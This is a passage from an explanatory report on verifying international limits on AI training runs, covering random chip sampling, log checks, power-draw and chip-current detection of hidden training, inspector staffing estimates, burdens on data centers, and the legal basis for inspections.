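This changes if inspectors can visit only one site at a time. If they examine ten chips per visit, they would almost certainly catch the run at the smallest site, and would catch it 98% of the time at the middle one and 62% at the largest. If they pick a site at random with equal odds, the operator uses the largest and faces a 21% chance of detection. The inspectors do better by visiting the largest site 44% of the time and the others about 28% each, which gives a 27% chance wherever the run is. Examining more chips per visit could raise that to at most one in three, because inspectors would still visit only one of the three sites. Because of the logs, four such visits to independently chosen sites would have a 72% chance of finding a run that stayed at one site.

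*Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) studies the general problem, in which there are many locations and the chance of detection differs at each. It assumes that both sides know these chances and choose at the same time. In related models called Stackelberg security games, the attacker first observes how the defender allocates its resources, including any randomization, and then picks one target. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) reports that such models have guided real security work for two decades and proposes using them to oversee AI development, for example to decide where to use limited checks.

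Rahman also points out that a raid on one site might expose a run spread over many small sites without stopping it, because some training methods carry on if a few sites drop out. Inspectors should therefore coordinate their visits.

### Do states behave like the players?

Inspection games assume that the inspector acts on what it finds, but treaties have often failed at that step. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, states have historically not used their right to demand a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected violator) when a great power backed the suspect. The publication proposes an AI inspectorate in which unusual computing activity would trigger such visits automatically, so that no government would have to make the accusation.

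If inspectors detect a run 90% of the time but there is only an even chance that anyone will punish it, the operator faces a 45% risk of punishment. Under the deterrence condition, the treaty then deters gains of up to about 0.8 times the loss from punishment, down from nine times if punishment always followed detection. Examining more chips barely helps, since even certain detection would raise the risk only to 50%.

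The models also leave out a reason for states to refuse inspection. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources. A country that feared what inspectors might learn about its data centers would assign a much higher cost to monitoring, and doubling the cost in Gan's example is enough to prevent an agreement.

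## What does a clean sample establish, and what should follow a suspicious one?

Suppose inspectors examine twelve chips in the reference facility and find nothing wrong with any of them. For n clean chips and a chip sensitivity of q, the sample-size formula, worked backward, gives the largest involved share φ that this result leaves open at confidence p:

φ = [1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)] / q

At 95% confidence, with a sensitivity of 100%, a clean sample from the 200,000 chips leaves open the following:

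| Clean chips | Largest involved share | Involved chips | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 78,600 | 6.1×10^26 FLOP |
| 12 | 22% | 44,200 | 3.4×10^26 FLOP |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9,700 | 7.6×10^25 FLOP |
| 459 | 0.65% | 1,300 | 1.0×10^25 FLOP |

Six clean chips are too few to rule out the reference run at this confidence. Twelve rule it out, but not a run about two-thirds its size. If the sensitivity is 50%, every share in the table doubles, and twelve clean chips no longer rule out the reference run.

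The limit covers only listed chips whose logs work and reach back to the time of the run.

### How likely is it that the operator is honest?

A confidence of 95% means that if the share of chips involved were above the limit, inspectors would draw a sample this clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance the operator obeyed the rule. That probability also depends on how suspicious the inspectors were beforehand.

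Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that an operator has done the reference run, and six chips come back clean. Out of 1,000 operators like this one, 100 would have done the run, and about ten of those would escape a sample of six. The other 900 would be honest and pass. So about ten of the 910 operators with clean samples would be guilty, or 1.1%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

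P(run | clean sample) = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Here π is the probability that the inspectors assign to a run before the inspection, and m is the chance that a sample misses the run. If π had been 50%, the same six chips would have lowered the inspectors' estimate to 8.9%.

The number of clean chips inspectors need also depends on how likely they thought the reference run was before sampling. By the same formula, bringing its probability below 1% takes seven clean chips if they start at 10%, and twelve if they start at 50%, perhaps after a tip from an employee. If there is an even chance that the operator has a trick that defeats every inspection, m cannot fall below 50%, and a starting probability of 50% cannot fall below a third, however many chips inspectors examine.

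### Honest chips that look suspicious

Logs can also look suspicious for innocent reasons. If this happens independently to one honest chip in a thousand, a sample of twelve honest chips will include at least one suspicious log about 1% of the time. A sample of 459, which gives a 99% chance of catching a run on 1% of the chips, will include at least one 37% of the time.

One suspicious chip in a large sample is weak evidence of a large training run. If inspectors thought there was a 5% chance of such a run before the visit, finding one or more suspicious chips should raise their estimate to only about 12%.

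Inspectors could wait for several suspicious chips before accusing anyone, or they could check each suspicious chip more closely. The table compares these rules for a sample of 459 chips. The last row assumes, using invented figures, that a transcript check confirms 95% of the chips that were involved in a large training run and wrongly implicates 1% of the suspicious chips that were not.

| Grounds for an accusation | Honest operator accused | Run on 1% of chips caught |
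|---|---|---|
| One suspicious chip | 37% | 99% |
| Three suspicious chips | 1.1% | 88% |
| One suspicious chip that also fails a transcript check | 0.5% | 99% |

Checking in two stages almost eliminates false accusations without missing many more runs. It also saves work because inspectors need the trusted cluster only for the chips that looked suspicious. Shavit suggests looking for easy, less precise tests that could prompt more demanding ones. However, the two stages must fail for different reasons. If a fault destroys both a chip's log and the operator's copy of the snapshot, an honest operator will fail both.

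The cheap stage cannot expose a forged history, so inspectors should also check a few transcripts at random.

### From a suspicious chip to an accusation

Nuclear inspectors also face false alarms. Under the IAEA's three-error rule, an item that matches its declaration fails about once in 370 measurements if errors follow a bell curve. In a set of 64 measurements, a state that had taken nothing would still have about a 16% chance of at least one failure.

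*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares an alarm about a chip to what the IAEA calls an anomaly. An anomaly starts an investigation but does not necessarily mean that a state has broken its agreement. A data-center operator may likewise have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declared work.

Baker and colleagues describe what inspectors could do about ambiguous evidence, in order of severity:

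1. They ask the operator to explain. Arms-control treaties have used standing commissions of experts for this, so that the parties can settle misunderstandings quickly.
2. They investigate the suspicious site or activity more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff.
3. They use methods that the treaty would not normally allow. The operator might let more of its own employees examine its declarations and, in the last resort, let inspectors read its code.
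4. In extreme cases, they demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. Governments impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability. This discourages an operator from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

The second step, drawing a fresh sample, helps distinguish an ordinary fault from a training run. If the first suspicious chip was just faulty, a fresh sample of 459 would contain about 0.5 suspicious chips on average. If a training run occupied 1% of the chips, the sample would contain about five. The prospect of a costly investigation also gives honest operators a reason to keep good logs.

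### Detecting training from a building's power use

Inspectors could also get evidence from outside the chips. In a large training run, the chips compute together for most of a second and then exchange results, which takes less power. The whole building's power use therefore rises and falls about once a second. It doesn't follow this regular pattern when the chips are answering users' questions.

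In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the building's power supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts because each training step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so they adapted an algorithm that astronomers use to track drifting signals in searches for gravitational waves. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

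The method was tested on a simulated data center where one job, either training or answering users, accounted for 90% of the peak power of the AI work. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 such recordings, so an inspector would get about three false alarms a day. A second test therefore adds up the evidence over time. It raised three alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

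The team also tried eight ways of disguising the training, and most barely affected detection. The strongest hid the run in up to 73% of the recordings, but a day of observation still caught 87% of 200 runs. In a test with a small language model, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same quality by 93%. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

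All the power data came from simulations. The training part is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own simulation of chips answering users, which they have not checked against real recordings. The chips' own power controls and other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. Batteries that smooth a building's power use could hide the rhythm, though inspectors could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

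Even a correct alarm does not show how large the run is. If a treaty allows small training runs, inspectors would still need logs and transcripts to find out whether this one broke the limit.

### Measuring the current of a single chip

Kimpson clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. He recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, answering prompts, training, or training disguised in various ways. His software learned only from the declared work and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

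On the test day, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, although 47 of them began while an alarm was already on. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and generated text for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but the period was so short that the true rate during text generation could be as high as about six an hour.

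Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large facility. If the rate held for all 200,000 chips in the reference case, inspectors would get about 23,000 false alarms an hour. Probes on a random sample of twelve chips would produce about 33 a day. Kimpson tested the method on one small model with 168 million parameters, and nobody has tried it on a cluster.

Kimpson's most useful result for inspectors concerns the recordings of declared work, which he calls the reference. Leaving a declared activity out of the reference entirely caused constant alarms, so the mistake was obvious. But in some cases where the reference was incomplete or contained training, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarms during declared work. Kimpson concludes that a lack of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works.

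He therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles what an operator might hide. Chip inspectors need similar tests. They could ask an operator to do a short training run on a few chips and then check that the logs record it. Without such a test, a clean sample might only mean that the logging doesn't work.

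Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a similar probe but trained their software on examples of both AI training and other work. It identified the type of work correctly in 97% of five-second recordings from one H200. They also tested it on four disguises it had not seen before. It caught at least 99% of the AI training under three of them and 48–88% under the fourth, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule designed for that disguise.

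### When do separate methods strengthen each other?

If detection methods fail independently, their chances of missing a run multiply. Suppose a power meter misses a disguised run 13% of the time, and inspectors want to miss it no more than 1% of the time overall. The chip sample can then miss it up to 7.7% of the time, since 13% of 7.7% is about 1%. In the reference facility, inspectors would then sample seven chips, instead of the twelve needed without the meter.

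But the simulated meter's misses are correlated from day to day. For 25 of the 200 disguised runs, the evidence did not build up, so the test would not have caught them however long it continued. If an operator knew that its run was in this group, the meter would add nothing, and inspectors would need all twelve chips.

Different methods can also fail for the same reason. If three independent methods each miss a run 30% of the time, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. But if a third of each method's misses come from a single trick that defeats all three, all three will miss the run 11% of the time.

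Baker and colleagues call their six approaches to verification "largely independent" and propose combining them so that each covers weaknesses in the others. Some do rely on different things, since a whistleblower doesn't need a secure chip and a power meter doesn't need the operator's firmware. But built-in counters and weight snapshots could both fail if an operator took control of the chip, and inspectors couldn't meter or sample a site they didn't know about.

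Two methods that rely on the same check can also fail together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an operator could do without using a suspicious amount of energy. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, they found that checking energy use alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. It fell to 5.9% when they assumed that inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and that other restrictions applied.

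If that result applied to the reference facility, it would limit hidden work to about 9×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, less than a fifth of the reference run. A clean sample of 50 chips would set about the same limit at 95% confidence. But both methods depend on re-running declared work, so a convincing false account of that work could defeat them.

### Is continuous measurement enough?

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue for using the counters that Nvidia chips already have. Their method reads nine of these once a second, including power use, temperature and memory use, without measurably slowing the chip or giving inspectors access to code, data or weights. A more detailed monitoring method they compare it with adds 1,200–5,300% to a program's running time.

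Gargiulo and Kulp object that an operator controls the software that reports the counters. The operator could send invented readings or replay old ones, and no improvement to the classifier could detect this. They prefer a probe owned by the inspectors, but admit that it requires physical access to the chips and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

Shavit wants inspectors to see the chips in person because a determined state could tamper with remote reports. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied building power, are more optimistic about measurement from outside. They argue that chip logs, network taps and interviews require trust in the operator's hardware or staff, whereas inspectors can own and seal a power meter.

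A power meter can show that something like training is happening now, even on chips that are exempt from logging. A sampled chip's log can show which run the chip worked on months earlier, and the run's transcript can show how large it was. Inspectors could use meter alarms to decide which buildings to sample more heavily, while keeping a random sample everywhere else. They would still have to visit to install the meters and check their seals.

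## What would a standing inspection programme need, and who has proposed one?

Shavit estimated in 2023 that about 232 inspectors could check the world's data-center chips for forbidden training runs, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate depends on guesses about how many chips there would be a few years later, how fast they would be, and how large a run governments would want to catch.

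### How many inspectors?

Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. A run that reaches this limit in 30 days needs about 1,270 of the chips (0.0127%), and 95% of those would log a snapshot in that time. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 2.3/(0.000127 × 0.95), or about 19,000 chips, every 30 days. That makes 232,000 chips a year, and Shavit supposes one inspector can check 1,000 a year.

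The number of chips and their speed affect how many inspectors are needed only through their product, the world's total computing power, which Shavit in effect set at 30 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The programme would need about 160 inspectors if these chips averaged the speed of one H100, and about 340 if they averaged 2.2 H100s, as Epoch AI's figures imply for the chips missing from Megaspeed. Shavit's guess is therefore still reasonable, but it will soon be out of date. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales have, a programme that needs 340 inspectors now would need 850 after one year and about 2,100 after two.

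The choice of limit makes a much bigger difference. The two lowest limits in this table come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty that Rahman used in his simulations. The other figures keep Shavit's assumptions, and inspectors are still sure of a 90% chance of detection only for runs at least twice the limit.

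| Limit on a run | Chips examined a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (draft treaty, further training of existing models) | 21 million | 21,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty, new models) | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP (Shavit's example) | 232,000 | 232 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (size of the reference run) | 4,600 | 5 |

At the lowest limit, inspectors would have to examine every chip in the world about twice a year, so sampling would save nothing.

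Nobody has tested whether one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or four or five every working day. Shavit thought this most plausible if operators sent the chips to a central place. Otherwise inspectors would spend much of their time travelling, because a random sample would be scattered across many sites. If the 10 million chips sat in racks of 72, inspectors would have to open about one rack in eight every month. The estimate of 232 inspectors also leaves out the staff who would run the trusted clusters and re-run training.

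CNAS's plan for checking that chips are still where they should be works out at about $370 per check. At that price, 232,000 checks would cost roughly $85 million a year. This is a low estimate because it leaves out inspectors' travel and the reading of logs. For comparison, the Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully make up for the bureau's lack of resources, which is one reason they want private auditors to do much of the work.

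### The burden on data centers

Avellar and Grunewald argue that removing chips for inspection would cause owners little trouble, since technicians already replace about 0.45% of chips a year, according to a study they cite. The argument is good when the limit is high, because inspectors who took 12 chips from the reference facility every 90 days would remove about 49 a year, adding 5% to the roughly 900 the operator would replace anyway. But Shavit's worldwide program would examine 2.3% of all chips each year, five times the replacement rate in the study, so the argument is weak there.

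Interruptions to training could be a greater burden than the loss of the chips. Removing one chip from a large training run stops the run until a spare replaces it and the software reloads the last checkpoint. None of the proposals gives the time needed to take a tray out of a liquid-cooled rack, so the half-hour stoppage per removal used here is an assumption. Six removals in 90 days would stop the run for three hours, or 0.14% of the time. But if inspectors took 19,000 chips a month worldwide, a legal run on 100,000 chips would lose 190 a month. If they took these one by one, the run would stop for 95 hours, or 13% of the month.

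Inspectors could avoid most of this by removing all the sampled chips at a site at once during planned maintenance, or by reading the logs with the chips in place. But waiting for maintenance gives the operator notice, and a chip that stays in its server is harder to examine for tampering.

Companies would also worry about what inspectors learn. In Shavit's design, inspectors receive hashes and learn from the trusted cluster only whether a check succeeded. Under the far more intrusive draft treaty, the operator would have to report all its training code and data before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be in the building and approve the run in writing. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, and the operator would log what they looked at. Scher and colleagues accept that the data may include medical records,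 bank records and trade secrets, and they list leaks among the agreement's risks.

Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, inspectors would learn a good deal about a company's buildings but nothing about its models. The company would hand over a rack map, shipping records and a list of serial numbers, and inspectors would add photographs tagged with time and place to a government database that would be valuable to thieves.

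Military and intelligence sites are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues would keep them under the treaty but rely more on automated checks there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They concede that other countries may find this unfair. It would also weaken sampling, which only works if someone can examine the chips. An exempt site with 15,900 H100s could finish the reference run in a year. Shavit's neutral inspection site offers a compromise, because only the sampled server would leave the building.

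### What each proposal does with sampling

Of these six proposals, only Shavit's is built around sampling chips to find out what they have computed. The later ones either sample chips to check that they are present or rely mainly on other methods.

| Proposal | Role of chip sampling | Main methods | Readiness, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Read logs of past work | Logs, transcripts, chip register | Several unsolved research problems |
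| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated 2024, posted online 2025 | Check that listed chips are present | Register, cameras, partial re-running of declared work | Presence checks feasible now but politically difficult |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | No separate role | Six independent layers | Whistleblowers and interviews soonest |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Not among the listed methods | Continuous monitoring on site | Feasible, but no political will |
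| Ansari, 2026 | Read logs, as one of 20 mechanisms | Domestic rules first, treaty checks later | Inspections now, proof of training after more research |
| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026 | Check serial numbers; request chips back | Documents, auditors, signal delay | About one year |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors with a register can count chips and install cameras without any new hardware. They would check what the chips are doing by adding up the chip-hours in the operator's declared work, re-running parts of it, and calculating whether enough hours remain for a forbidden run. Because this method accounts for every chip, it leaves the operator less room to hide a run than random sampling does, but inspectors have much more to check.

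Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and designed several layers of verification, each intended to verify compliance on its own. One layer depends on security features inside the chip, and reading the logs of sampled chips would be one way to use it. The researchers expect this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a severe weakness is that a state may not trust the company that made the chip. They recommend running pilot programs and having friendly experts attack the layer before any government depends on it.

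The draft treaty would have inspectors, cameras and sensors monitor chips continuously at declared facilities, rather than rely on a small inspectorate. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into these facilities, and would update their registers at least every 90 days. Each site would have to be accessible to inspectors, which might mean within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. If the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite all held AI chips, two inspectors at each would total 670 to 2,650. Sampling would need about 2,300 inspectors at a limit of 10^24 FLOP, so it would have no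 clear advantage in staff, and resident inspectors might catch a run while it was still going on.

Ansari calls physical inspection deployable today and puts it at the core of treaty verification, but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous. He rates the methods for proving what a chip computed separately, as still needing research. Avellar and Grunewald would check how customers use their chips without such proof, by comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business and auditing how much computing cloud companies provide. Because visits are expensive, they would reserve them for high-risk exports.

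### Sovereignty and falling compute needs

States may object to foreign inspectors on principle. Ansari finds this kind of objection strongest against remote off-switches, which would give the few countries that produce advanced chips power over everyone else's data centers. Inspections require a state to give up less control. The IAEA, for example, works with the consent of the countries it inspects and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

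The terms of a treaty could still make inspections hard to accept. Under the draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that these two countries matter most in AI, and would allow the council to grow. They also say that gathering chips into declared sites would make it easier to disable them if a country broke the agreement. A government that feared an attack would see that as a reason not to declare its chips.

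Falling compute needs are a more serious problem for sampling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. If governments lowered the limit at the same pace, the required sample would triple every year. Even with no new chips, Shavit's 232 inspectors would become about 700 after one year and 6,300 after three. A single invention can also reduce compute needs suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold saving, according to the same research.

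Shavit replies that frontier runs grow along with the stock of chips. That is good enough for a treaty meant to slow the frontier or make it visible, but not for one meant to keep a particular ability out of reach for decades. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research on training methods and chip design, though they admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Ansari proposes adjusting the limits continually and eventually adding tests of what models can do, which chip logs cannot show.

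### What the law allows

No government appears to have adopted or proposed a law that would let inspectors draw a random sample of chips and read the records of the chips' work. The closest American bill is the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are located. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate's defense bill contains a companion version, but neither seems to have become law by early December. For checking location, the House bill calls only for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate".

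American export rules already provide part of what a presence check needs. BIS can visit buyers and review shipping documents, and foreign data centers in its "validated end user" program must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to require such logs from other buyers too, who currently have no duty to keep them, and to accredit outside auditors. No system for accrediting them exists yet.

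Rules about training itself rely on what companies report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. Shavit's example uses the same threshold, so his 232,000 samples a year are roughly what it would take to check worldwide for undeclared runs above it. The United States had a reporting rule for large runs under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. According to Ansari, none of the three has an independent technical way to verify the reported figures.

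A treaty would also need domestic laws, since private companies own most of the chips. Congress had to pass an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation, if it had to move chips into declared sites. They would leave chips in large data centers where they are, privately owned but monitored.
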